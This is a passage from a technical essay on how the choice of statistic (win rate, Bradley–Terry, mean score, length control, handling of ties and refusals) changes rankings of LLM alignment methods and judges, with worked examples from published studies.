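R leads on Rank Centrality because it beats W, the method with the highest mean win rate. W would lead instead in a common version that also lets the person stay with the current method. Frauen and colleagues' framework can estimate each of these scores without the bias that comes from a wrong formula, but it does not determine which score a developer should want.

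Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object to any ranking based only on overall win rates. They describe two populations choosing among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, opinions are more varied. Every pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks them from *a* to *f* in both. Everyone in the second population would find their favorite by trying the top three, but 40% of the first would see only the three models they like least.

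The researchers propose a condition called local stability to protect such minorities. For every *k*, and for every model *a* outside the top *k*,

$$\text{share of users who prefer }a\text{ to all of the top }k\;\le\;\frac1k$$

The divided population violates this at *k* = 3, because 40% of people prefer *f* to all of the top three, which is more than the limit of a third. Their algorithm satisfies the condition approximately by adding models in rounds, each time choosing for the people whom the earlier choices serve badly. It needs several comparisons from each person, because overall win rates do not show which people share tastes.

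Haghtalab and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on LMArena data. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and invented a population of 20 groups, basing each group on one of the largest categories of prompts instead of the tastes of actual users. When people within a group had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at *k* = 4 and *k* = 5. With more variety within groups, it did so only at *k* = 5, and with the most variety it never did. The new rankings were stable throughout.

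Local stability is useful when people choose for themselves from a list. It does not help a developer who must deploy one alignment method for everyone, because at *k* = 1 the limit is 100% and any method satisfies it.

### When one ranking is enough

Researchers can check whether a single scale fits by looking for cycles larger than sampling error would produce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any three methods add up to zero:

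$$\ln\frac{P(X\text{ beats }Y)}{P(Y\text{ beats }X)}+\ln\frac{P(Y\text{ beats }Z)}{P(Z\text{ beats }Y)}+\ln\frac{P(Z\text{ beats }X)}{P(X\text{ beats }Z)}=0$$

For R, W and N, the sum is 1.18. With 800 independent comparisons per pair, its standard error would be about 0.13, so chance could not explain it. For GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in Xu and colleagues' example, the absolute value of the sum is 0.19. If the 805 instructions had produced independent win-or-lose verdicts, the standard error would again be about 0.13, and chance could easily produce a sum that large. The actual error was probably smaller, because the judge gave graded preferences and compared all three models on the same instructions. Even so, 20 models form 1,140 sets of three, and some would have a sum this large by chance.

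Huang and colleagues tested how well a Bradley–Terry model fits whole sets of comparisons. They fitted the model to some of the questions, used it to predict the results on others, and compared its predictions with those based on each pair's observed win rate. They also ran three checks of the model's fit to the original data, including one for cycles. With GPT-5 as judge and no questions removed, two of MT-Bench's eight categories failed at least two of the four checks, two failed one, and four passed them all. On average, the model predicted new results slightly better than the observed win rates did. This does not prove that a single scale is correct, because 190 separate win rates estimated from a few dozen questions are noisy, and a simpler model can predict better even when it is somewhat wrong. The test becomes more demanding with more questions.

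The methods can have a single ranking even if the Bradley–Terry formula gets their win rates wrong. If the true win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the ranking will be the same under every baseline and every pool of rivals. With a few alignment methods, a researcher can check this by running a round robin, judging each pair in both presentation orders, and ranking the methods against each baseline. To see whether the ranking changes more than chance would explain, the researcher can simulate the same study many times from the fitted Bradley–Terry model and count how often the ranking changes in the simulations.

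If one method wins every direct match and has the highest win rate against every baseline, a developer can choose it without knowing whether the methods below it form a cycle. But none of these checks would detect the divided population that Haghtalab and colleagues describe, because its overall preferences are the same under every baseline. Before using one ranking for everyone, a researcher also needs to know whether different groups of users would choose different methods.

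## Whether results from different prompts can be pooled

A method's overall score combines its results on prompts that may have little in common, such as easy and hard questions or requests in different languages. The average can hide a decline on one kind of prompt. In a Simpson reversal, one method scores higher than another on every kind of prompt but lower overall.

### When a reversal is possible

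The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data. The share of patients who died was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China. This was possible only because the age mix of patients differed between the two countries.

Two mean scores can't reverse in this way if both methods face the same prompts with the same weights. Let *a<sub>g</sub>* and *b<sub>g</sub>* be the mean scores of methods A and B on group *g*, and let *w<sub>g</sub>* be the group's share of the prompts. The gap between the overall means is

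$$\sum_g w_g a_g-\sum_g w_g b_g=\sum_g w_g\,(a_g-b_g)$$

If A leads in every group, every difference on the right is positive, and so is their weighted sum. A must therefore lead overall, however the prompts are grouped. The same proof applies to win rates against a common baseline, as long as every prompt stays in the calculation for both methods.

The proof fails if B's results have different weights, *v<sub>g</sub>*. The gap then has two parts:

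$$\sum_g w_g a_g-\sum_g v_g b_g=\sum_g w_g\,(a_g-b_g)+\sum_g (w_g-v_g)\,b_g$$

The difference between the pooled means of methods A and B has two parts. The first is the difference between the two methods' scores on A's mix of prompts. The second is the difference between B's score on A's mix and its score on B's mix. A can score higher than B on the same mix and still have the lower pooled mean if A's mix is so much harder that the second part outweighs the first. This can't happen if A's lowest mean on any group of prompts is above B's highest.

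The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That figure is of limited help here because researchers can divide prompts in many ways and methods may lose different prompts for systematic reasons. On Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, different pairs of models are also compared on different prompts. Bakshi and colleagues checked whether this explained their finding that votes between versions of one model are unusually decisive. They reweighted each pair's votes to a common mix of prompts, and their estimate did not change.

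Equal weights preserve the order of two methods but not the size of the gap in their Bradley–Terry strengths. Suppose one method beats the baseline on 90% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones, and another beats it on 70% and 10%. The gap in log-odds is 1.35 for both kinds of prompt. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the overall win rates are 60% and 40%, and the gap in log-odds is only 0.81, so a single strength per method would understate the difference.

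### How dropping ties can cause a reversal

Even when two methods answer the same prompts, excluding some of the results can leave them with different mixes of prompts. Suppose methods A and B are each compared with the same baseline on 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones.

| | A: wins, losses, ties | B: wins, losses, ties | A, ties dropped | B, ties dropped | A, ties as half | B, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
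| Easy | 9, 1, 90 | 80, 20, 0 | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.54 | **0.80** |
| Hard | 30, 70, 0 | 2, 8, 90 | **0.30** | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.47** |
| All | 39, 71, 90 | 82, 28, 90 | 0.35 | **0.75** | 0.42 | **0.64** |

With ties dropped, A leads on both easy and hard prompts, but B leads by 39 points overall. A's remaining comparisons are mostly on hard prompts, and B's are mostly on easy ones. In the formula above, A gains 10 points from its lead within the groups and loses 49 because of its harder mix of prompts.

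Counting ties as half-wins keeps all 200 prompts for both methods, so pooling can't reverse the ranking, and B leads in each group and overall. Dropping ties but weighting the two groups equally also prevents a reversal, and A then leads by 0.60 to 0.50. Both calculations are consistent across groups, yet they favor different methods, so fixing the weights doesn't determine how ties should count.

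A's leads within the groups are also weak evidence, because each depends on a rate calculated from only ten decided comparisons. The two 10-point leads have standard errors of about 10 and 13 points. With a hundred times as many prompts and the same proportions, chance would no longer explain the leads, and the reversal would remain.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Besides ties, researchers may exclude cases where a model refuses a request or a judge gives a verdict that a program can't read. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect the judgments of language models, could not read 28.4% of the answers from Qwen3 30B, but only 0.05% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate also varied with the experimental condition. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test and another declined none.

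Comparing only the answered items can therefore mean comparing different sets of items. *JudgeSense* points out that when the change under study affects whether a judge answers, restricting the analysis to answered items also selects them by an outcome of that change, much as restricting survival curves to initially correct answers did. Grouping prompts by a difficulty rating assigned in advance avoids this problem, because the methods can't affect the rating.

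Sometimes the refusals are part of what the researcher wants to measure. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts about some demographic groups more often than others. A bias score calculated after removing the refusals can't detect that difference. The cause of the difference is less clear, because prompts about North Koreans, for example, may have triggered refusals related to sanctions.

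One remedy is to keep every item and give each missing answer a fixed score. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable answers as wrong, so a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping difficult questions. This rule suits an exam, but a safety test needs a different one for requests that a model should refuse.

Another remedy is to use only the questions that every model answered. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, did this for 17 models and kept 187 of 222 questions. No score moved by more than 1.3 percentage points, and the top eight models kept their ranks. This method compares all models on the same questions, but it discards usable answers to any question that another model left blank. The set of questions, and possibly the ranking, then depends on which models took part.

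Researchers can also calculate how far the missing answers could move the result. If the 90 ties for each method in the example were missing verdicts instead, A's true win rate could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.65 and B's from 0.41 to 0.86. These ranges overlap, so the data wouldn't establish which method was better. *AMEL* made a similar check by filling in every unreadable answer in the most and least favorable ways. It describes both extremes as implausible, since they require all the missing answers to move the result in the same direction.

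### Averages of ratios and ratios of totals

A win rate with ties dropped is a ratio whose denominator varies between groups. Researchers can combine such ratios in two ways. If *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of wins in group *i*, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of decided comparisons and there are *m* groups, the choices are

$$\text{ratio of totals}=\frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i d_i},\qquad\text{average of ratios}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\frac{n_i}{d_i}$$

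The ratio of totals weights every decided comparison equally, while the average of ratios weights every group equally. In the example, B leads 0.75 to 0.35 on the ratio of totals, but A leads 0.60 to 0.50 on the average of ratios.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, studied the same discrepancy between the score a model optimizes during training and the score used to evaluate it. They show that the two scores agree if all the denominators are equal or all the ratios are equal. Accuracy avoids the discrepancy because each question adds one to its denominator. The scores can differ for precision, the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, because the model's output determines how many positive labels there are. If a safety filter flags two responses in one group and 200 in another, averaging the two precision figures gives each flag in the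 first group 100 times the weight of each flag in the second.

Which calculation is right depends on the purpose. The ratio of totals estimates the chance of winning a randomly chosen decided comparison. The average of ratios describes a randomly chosen group, but a group with few decided comparisons can make it very noisy, and one with none makes it undefined. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calculates the proportion for each test scenario and then averages the proportions. Its sensitivity analysis, which covers 48 combinations of choices about refusals, duplicates and scenarios with few valid answers, also includes the pooled proportion. Such an analysis lets readers check whether a result depends on one of these choices.

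### Improvements that hide a decline

Simpson reversals require unequal weights, but an average can hide a decline even when every method answers every question. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with DPO to reduce gender bias, then tested them for other kinds of bias on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. The other half give enough information to identify the right person.

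Accuracy over all questions rose for every attribute in all three models, including age, religion and nationality. The results for physical appearance show what the overall figures hide:

| Model | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.66% → 75.11% | 88.77% → **77.75%** | 47.33% → 72.46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.76% → 65.74% | 57.60% → **43.26%** | 67.95% → 88.20% |
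| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.47% → 80.65% | 88.07% → **85.66%** | 66.88% → 75.63% |

All three models became less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Averaging over attributes would have hidden this decline too, since average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose for every model. Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability.

Accuracy fell on ambiguous questions but rose by more on clear ones, so the overall average went up. Paraschou and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, but the usual definition requires accuracy to fall on both kinds of question while rising overall. The mix of questions was also fixed by design, so such a reversal is impossible when every answer is counted. Qwen is the cleanest case because all its answers about physical appearance were valid. It gave 19 fewer correct answers to the 788 ambiguous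 questions and 69 more to the 788 clear ones, so its total rose by 50.

Mistral's results are harder to interpret because the training also taught it to answer in the required format. Before training, it gave valid answers to 757 of the ambiguous questions and 714 of the clear ones. Afterwards, it gave valid answers to all but one. The percentages in the table leave out invalid answers. If invalid answers count as wrong, Mistral's accuracy on ambiguous questions falls from 85.3% before training to 77.7% after, a decline of 7.6 points instead of 11, and its improvement on clear questions is 30 points instead of 25.

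The study's significance tests should also be read with caution, because one table lists a *p*-value of 1.611, and a *p*-value cannot exceed 1. The decline in the physical appearance category doesn't depend on that entry. But a wrong answer to an ambiguous question shows only that the model named someone without enough information, and that person may not fit the stereotype. One possible explanation for the whole pattern is that training made the models more likely to name a person, which would help on clear questions and hurt on ambiguous ones.

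Whether the training made a model more accurate about physical appearance depends on how often people ask each kind of question. BBQ's even split between ambiguous and disambiguated questions is a design choice. With the changes in the table, overall accuracy would rise only if ambiguous questions made up less than about 59% of the total for Llama, 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. Someone who considers an unfounded accusation worse than an unnecessary "unknown" would give the ambiguous questions even more weight.

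A stable average can also hide changes on individual prompts that are mostly noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, took two models' responses to 500 prompts and had GPT-4.1 judge them several times. Rerunning the judge with nothing changed moved the overall score by about one point on a 100-point scale, but it changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so most of the changes canceled out.

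Yorke then told the judge to put accuracy first. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, although the overall score fell by only 0.49 points. Comparison with unchanged reruns suggests that the new instructions accounted for only about 6 or 7 of those 26.9 percentage points. BBQ has an answer key, so it avoids this kind of noise. In studies that use a judge, researchers need a similar rerun before they attribute changes on individual prompts to an alignment method.

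### Correlation across prompts and within them

Pooling can also make a judge look more useful than it is. Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones over all prompts and responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported such correlations with experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. The correlation can be high because the judge's scores reflect which prompts tend to get good responses, even if they don't identify the best response to a given prompt.

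In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores for four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with reference scores released with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Write these shares as *b<sub>J</sub>* and *b<sub>R</sub>*. The overall correlation is then

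$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_J\,b_R}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_J)(1-b_R)}$$

The second term is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about the prompts. A judge that chose among the responses at random but kept the same agreement about prompts would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

This matters for Best-of-N sampling, where the judge has to choose among responses to one prompt. Landesberg measures how much of the possible gain it captures:

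$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{mean quality of judge's choices}-\text{mean quality of random choices}}{\text{mean quality of best choices}-\text{mean quality of random choices}}$$

GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Recovery is the average gain divided by the average possible gain, so prompts with a large possible gain count for more. Averaging a separate ratio for each prompt would weight all prompts equally, but the ratio is undefined when all four responses are equally good.

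The choice of responses can also inflate the correlation. When the paper added deliberately unhelpful responses to the data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at distinguishing the original responses.

A comparison of five judges on 500 prompts gives a more mixed result. In this small sample, the overall correlation exaggerated how well the judges could choose. It was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, from 0.87 against 0.70 for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 against 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B. But it ranked the judges in the same order as the share of the possible gain they recovered. The within-prompt correlation put GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude recovered more of the gain (47.7% against 43.6%).

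Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable check on a judge used to rank whole models. A weak judge can rank models well because averaging over thousands of prompts reduces the effect of its random errors. But neither correlation shows directly whether the judge's errors favor one model.

### Separate rankings for different groups

If methods perform differently on different kinds of prompt, researchers can publish a ranking for each kind. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue for this using about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 to groups of votes defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

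They then looked for a small set of rankings that would represent most votes. A ranking covers a vote if the probability it gives the winner of winning meets a chosen threshold. At the same threshold, five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking.

The 96% is much weaker evidence than it appears, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings covers it. Any ranking with widely spaced strengths, paired with its reverse, would cover 100% of votes without describing anyone's preferences, because one of the two would always give the winner a high probability. A fairer test would assign each vote to a ranking by its language and task, before looking at who won. Moondra and colleagues compare each group's ranking with the global one on that group's votes, and the language rankings do better, but they use the same votes to fit the rankings.

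Small groups make this problem worse. The study accepts groups with as few as 50 votes, and a ranking based on so few votes can fit chance results closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model needs a chain of comparisons connecting every model to every other. Connecting 52 models takes at least 51 pairings, so 50 votes can't connect them all. In an Italian creative writing example from Moondra and colleagues, voters preferred one model to a second and a third to a fourth. No vote connected the two pairs, but the fitted ranking still ordered all four.

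About 72% of the decisive votes had an opposing vote on the same pair of models. The paper treats this as a sign of conflicting groups, but a single group that split 64 to 36 on every pair would give the same figure. The paper also says that a 50-point gap in rating implies a win probability of only 0.53, but its own base-10 formula gives 0.57. Its best evidence for real differences between languages is that scores were more spread out in language groups than in random ones, which is persuasive only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

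*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on the half of each benchmark's questions that showed the least difference between model families after allowing for overall ability. It then counted how often models within one percentage point of each other changed places. For a stricter comparison, it compared this count with the counts from 1,000 matched random selections of questions. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Researchers could similarly check whether a subgroup's ranking differs from the overall ranking more than the rankings of random subgroups of the same size do.

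Separate rankings also give developers more results to choose from. If two methods are equally good and a developer runs two-sided tests at the 5% level on 20 independent groups of prompts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will show a significant lead for the developer's own method. Such a lead would be easier to judge if the developer chose the groups before seeing the results and published the results for all of them.

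Rankings can also adapt to prompts without fitting each group separately. Haghtalab and colleagues describe Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which makes Bradley–Terry scores depend on the prompt.

Separate rankings are most useful when people know which group their prompts belong to and can choose a model accordingly. An Arabic speaker can use a ranking for Arabic if it has enough votes. A developer who must deploy one model for everyone still has to decide how much each group counts. For the Llama model trained against gender bias, the developer would have to estimate whether more than about 59% of users' questions about physical appearance will be ambiguous, and how much worse a mistake on those questions would be than a mistake on the others.

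## How often published rankings change when the statistic changes

Changing the statistic often reorders the middle of a published ranking, but less often changes which method comes first. Direct evidence on alignment methods is limited to a handful of comparisons that report more than one statistic for the same outputs. The most detailed of these reports both ordinary and length-controlled win rates.

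### Length-controlled win rate

Judge models tend to favor longer answers, so a method can raise its win rate by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a correction for the benchmark's 805 instructions. They ask what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's existing verdicts:

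$$\ln\frac{P(m\text{ beats }b\mid x)}{1-P(m\text{ beats }b\mid x)}=(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between model *m* and baseline *b*. The second depends on the difference in length between their responses, divided by its standard deviation *s*. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The third term accounts for the difficulty *γ<sub>x</sub>* of instruction *x*. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions, with the length term set to zero.

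Suppose the quality term is −0.5, *φ* is 1 and the difficulty term is zero. If the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.76, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 38% to 57%.

Both win rates use the same verdicts, but the raw rate measures how often the model's actual responses win, while the length-controlled rate estimates how often they would win if the compared responses were equally long. If the longer responses contain useful detail, correcting for length may remove part of a real advantage.

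Correcting for answer length moved some models many places on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, which had more than 120 models. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%, a change far larger than sampling error. Two versions of Mistral trained with the preference-optimization methods DPO and KTO each fell eight places. But a large change in rank doesn't always mean a large change in win rate. Guanaco-13B, near the bottom, fell 12 places when its win rate went from 3.5% to 3.0%.

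The correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (*p* = 0.07). It also made the win rate harder to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that different length instructions still moved one model's length-controlled rate from 23% to 29%.

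### Nine preference-optimization methods

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared nine preference-optimization methods on four starting models. Their own method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token. It had the highest raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for every starting model.

The order below SimPO is less stable. Comparing nine methods on each of four starting models gives 144 pairs (36 per model). Raw and length-controlled win rates put 20 of these pairs (14%) in opposite orders. Twelve of the 20 reversals occur on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where CPO falls from second by raw win rate to eighth by length-controlled win rate, and R-DPO, which penalizes length during training, rises from seventh to second. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

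Many of these reversals could be due to chance. With 805 win-or-lose verdicts, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the gap between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent. The actual standard errors are probably smaller, because the judge gives graded probabilities and all the methods answer the same instructions. In 17 of the 20 reversals, at least one of the two gaps is under 2 points.

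The other three reversals all involve CPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, CPO leads R-DPO by 4.3 points on raw win rate and trails by 3.5 on the length-controlled rate. Neither gap is conclusive on its own, but the 7.8-point swing is harder to attribute to chance because both rates use the same verdicts. CPO also fell on Qwen3-8B in Qu and colleagues' comparison, so length affects its rank in more than one study and on more than one model.

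### Mean accuracy and mean win rate

We can also use the SimPO paper's results to compare a mean score with a mean win rate. The paper reports each method's accuracy on six standard tests, including GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and the average of the six. The same accuracies let us compute each method's mean win rate against the other eight, counting ties as half. The tests have answer keys, so no judge is needed to score them.

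For each starting model, the table shows how many of the 36 pairs change order and which method comes first. A pair that ties on either statistic does not count as changing order.

| Starting model | Reversed: raw or length-controlled win rate | First place | Reversed: mean accuracy or mean win rate | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 3 | SimPO on both | 3 | KTO on both |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12 | SimPO on both | 6 | DPO, then R-DPO |
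| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1 | SimPO on both | 11 | ORPO on both |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | SimPO on both | 18 | CPO, then R-DPO |
| All | 20 of 144 | | 38 of 144 | |

Replacing mean accuracy with mean win rate reverses the order of 26% of method pairs and changes the leader for two of the four starting models. The most extreme case is R-DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It has the lowest mean accuracy of the nine methods (65.2%) but the highest mean win rate (0.71). CPO has the highest mean accuracy (67.2%) but a mean win rate of 0.54.

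GSM8K accounts for this reversal. R-DPO beats CPO on four tests by a combined 11.7 points and loses on the other two by a combined 23.8, of which 23.5 come from GSM8K. Without GSM8K, R-DPO would have the highest mean as well. Training with R-DPO lowered the starting model's GSM8K accuracy from 68.7% to 43.9%, but in the mean win rate this drop counts only as last place on one test. As in the study of training against gender bias, an overall figure can improve or look strong while performance on one kind of question gets much worse.

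The drop on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance. R-DPO's first place on mean win rate is less certain, because it depends partly on leads of only one or two points on other tests. The change of leader on Mistral-7B-Instruct depends on an even smaller lead, with DPO's mean accuracy only 0.1 points above R-DPO's.

For safety training, the clearest reversal is between RAD and Safe RLHF, which rank in opposite order on mean cost and tail cost. On each measure, the difference between the two methods was more than four times its standard deviation across training runs.

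### Larger benchmarks

Studies of other systems show how the design of a comparison affects the number of reversals. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) ranks language models by win rate and by four rating algorithms: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain with a random walk much like Rank Centrality's. It uses two sets of human votes. One contains 244,978 Chatbot Arena matches among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 matches per model. The other, SLAM, contains 2,858 matches among 11 models, with 501 to 529 matches per model.

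Rank correlations between the ranking methods were 0.74–0.94 on the Arena data and 0.89–0.99 on SLAM. Bradley–Terry and win rate had a correlation of 0.91 on the Arena data, which corresponds to a typical difference of about seven places among 57 models. Their correlation on SLAM was 0.98, about what two swaps between neighboring models would produce in a ranking of 11.

Much of the disagreement arises because models face opponents of different strengths, which Bradley–Terry accounts for and a raw win rate does not. Alignment studies that compare every method with the same baseline on the same prompts do not have this problem. Daynauth and colleagues did not test which individual changes of rank exceeded sampling error. They found that Elo can rank the same matches differently from run to run, because its ratings depend on the order of the matches. Two runs on SLAM ranked a pair of models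 differently even though each used 10,000 random orderings.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares about 20 methods for correcting a classifier's reported probabilities, so that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. It groups nearly 2,000 experiments into seven benchmarks and combines the results in four ways: mean win rate, Elo scores from a Bradley–Terry model, mean improvement in prediction error, and significance tests on average ranks.

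When every method runs on every experiment, mean win rate, Bradley–Terry scores and average rank put the methods in the same order, apart from how they treat ties. Only mean improvement takes the size of each gain into account, so the four statistics produce only two substantially different orders.

The leader by mean win rate differs from the leader by mean improvement on at least two of the seven benchmarks. On one with 520 experiments, structured matrix scaling has the highest mean win rate, but CatBoost, a general-purpose machine learning method, has the largest mean improvement, at 0.0065 (95% margin of error 0.0064) compared with 0.0063 (margin 0.0039) for structured matrix scaling. On another, with only 13 experiments, Venn-Abers calibration is fourth by mean win rate and first by mean improvement, and its lead is also much smaller than the margins of error. These margins are for each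 method separately, so they may overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two methods tested on the same experiments. Even so, neither change of leader is well established. On the benchmark based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, the top five methods are in the same order by both statistics.

According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Stanford's HELM project originally used mean win rate because its tests have different metrics, which are hard to average. HELM switched to mean scores in 2025 for reasons that concern the general properties of the two statistics, so the switch alone does not show how many models changed places.

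### When statistics agree

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that the choice of statistic often makes little difference. The researchers ranked 18 language models on their responses to two sets of prompts and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. When judges picked the better response in every pair, ranking by Bradley–Terry strength and ranking by win rate gave the same correlation with the human ranking, to four decimal places. This held for all four judges in the main results, on both sets of prompts.

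That agreement follows from the design, in which every model met every other equally often. When Gao and colleagues compared each model only with GPT-4, the two correlations differed by at most about 0.01. They differed more when judges used a five-point scale that allowed ties and strong preferences. For example, with GPT-4-turbo as judge and GPT-4 as the only opponent, the correlations on AlpacaEval prompts were 0.87 for Bradley–Terry and 0.71 for win rate.

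The choice of statistic also mattered more for some judges than for others when the judges scored each response separately. The table shows, for AlpacaEval prompts, how many of the 153 pairs of models each ranking put in the opposite order to the human ranking. For Bradley–Terry, the researchers converted the scores into wins and losses on each prompt.

| Judge | Mean score | Median score | Bradley–Terry |
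|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46 | 66 | 21 |

With Llama as judge, the median and Bradley–Terry rankings must disagree on at least 45 pairs, since one has 66 errors and the other has 21. Gao and colleagues explain that the weaker judges gave most responses nearly the same score. Averaging over all prompts obscured the small differences between models, but comparing scores on the same prompt preserved them. They also cite Peyrard and colleagues, who in 2021 favored Bradley–Terry over the mean and median for combining such scores.

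But pairwise statistics did not always help a weak judge. When Mixtral-8x7B judged responses to prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the mean produced 37 errors and Bradley–Terry produced 61.

For the two GPT-4 judges, all three statistics were about equally accurate, but they may still have ranked the models differently, because two rankings can each have about 20 errors on different pairs. The 18 models also differed widely in ability, and agreement with the human ranking fell sharply for models of similar strength. Applying different alignment methods to the same starting model often produces models of similar strength. With GPT-4o as judge, Kendall's correlation fell by about 25 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, when the comparison included only models within about 40 Arena rating points of each other. A gap of 40 points corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

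### How many tests a developer has to win

The statistic also affects how much a developer can gain by training for a benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. It assumes that training on a test gives the model a perfect score on that test and changes nothing else. For each statistic, the table shows the median of this number across all models on a leaderboard.

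| Statistic | MMLU: 22 models, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard: 4,507 models, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | **44.5 (78%)** | **22 (92%)** |

Mean win rate is harder to manipulate than mean score. Suppose a model scores 60% on every test and the leader scores 70%. A perfect score gains the model 40 points on a test, so it can make up its average deficit of 10 points by training on a quarter of the tests. Now suppose the model beats half its rivals on each test and the leader beats 95% of them. The model can beat at most 100% of its rivals on a test, so a perfect score raises its win rate there by at most 50 points. To make up its average deficit of 45 points, it has to train on 90% of the tests.

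These figures describe a typical model, which may start far from the top. Models already near the top need to train on fewer tasks to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could get there by training on five tasks or fewer when ranked by mean score, compared with 0.5% when ranked by mean win rate. On MMLU the shares are 14% and 5%, but these are only three models and one model out of 22.

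The paper also proves that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tests that would take a developer the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, since the researchers found exact solutions for both leaderboards with standard software. Their assumptions favor the developer, because in practice training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and may lower scores on other tests.

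The analysis does not measure how often honest rankings change. However, the same difference between the statistics also affects a method whose large gains on a few tests are genuine.

### Conditions for a reversal

Two statistics are likely to disagree when methods differ in something that only one of the statistics takes into account. That difference was response length for CPO, a large loss on one test for R-DPO, and very poor worst responses for Flan-T5 in IBM's comparison. Uneven schedules can also cause disagreement, as can changes of baseline when preferences don't fit a single scale. Without any of these, two statistics may be guaranteed to give the same order, as Bradley–Terry and mean win rate are in a complete round robin.

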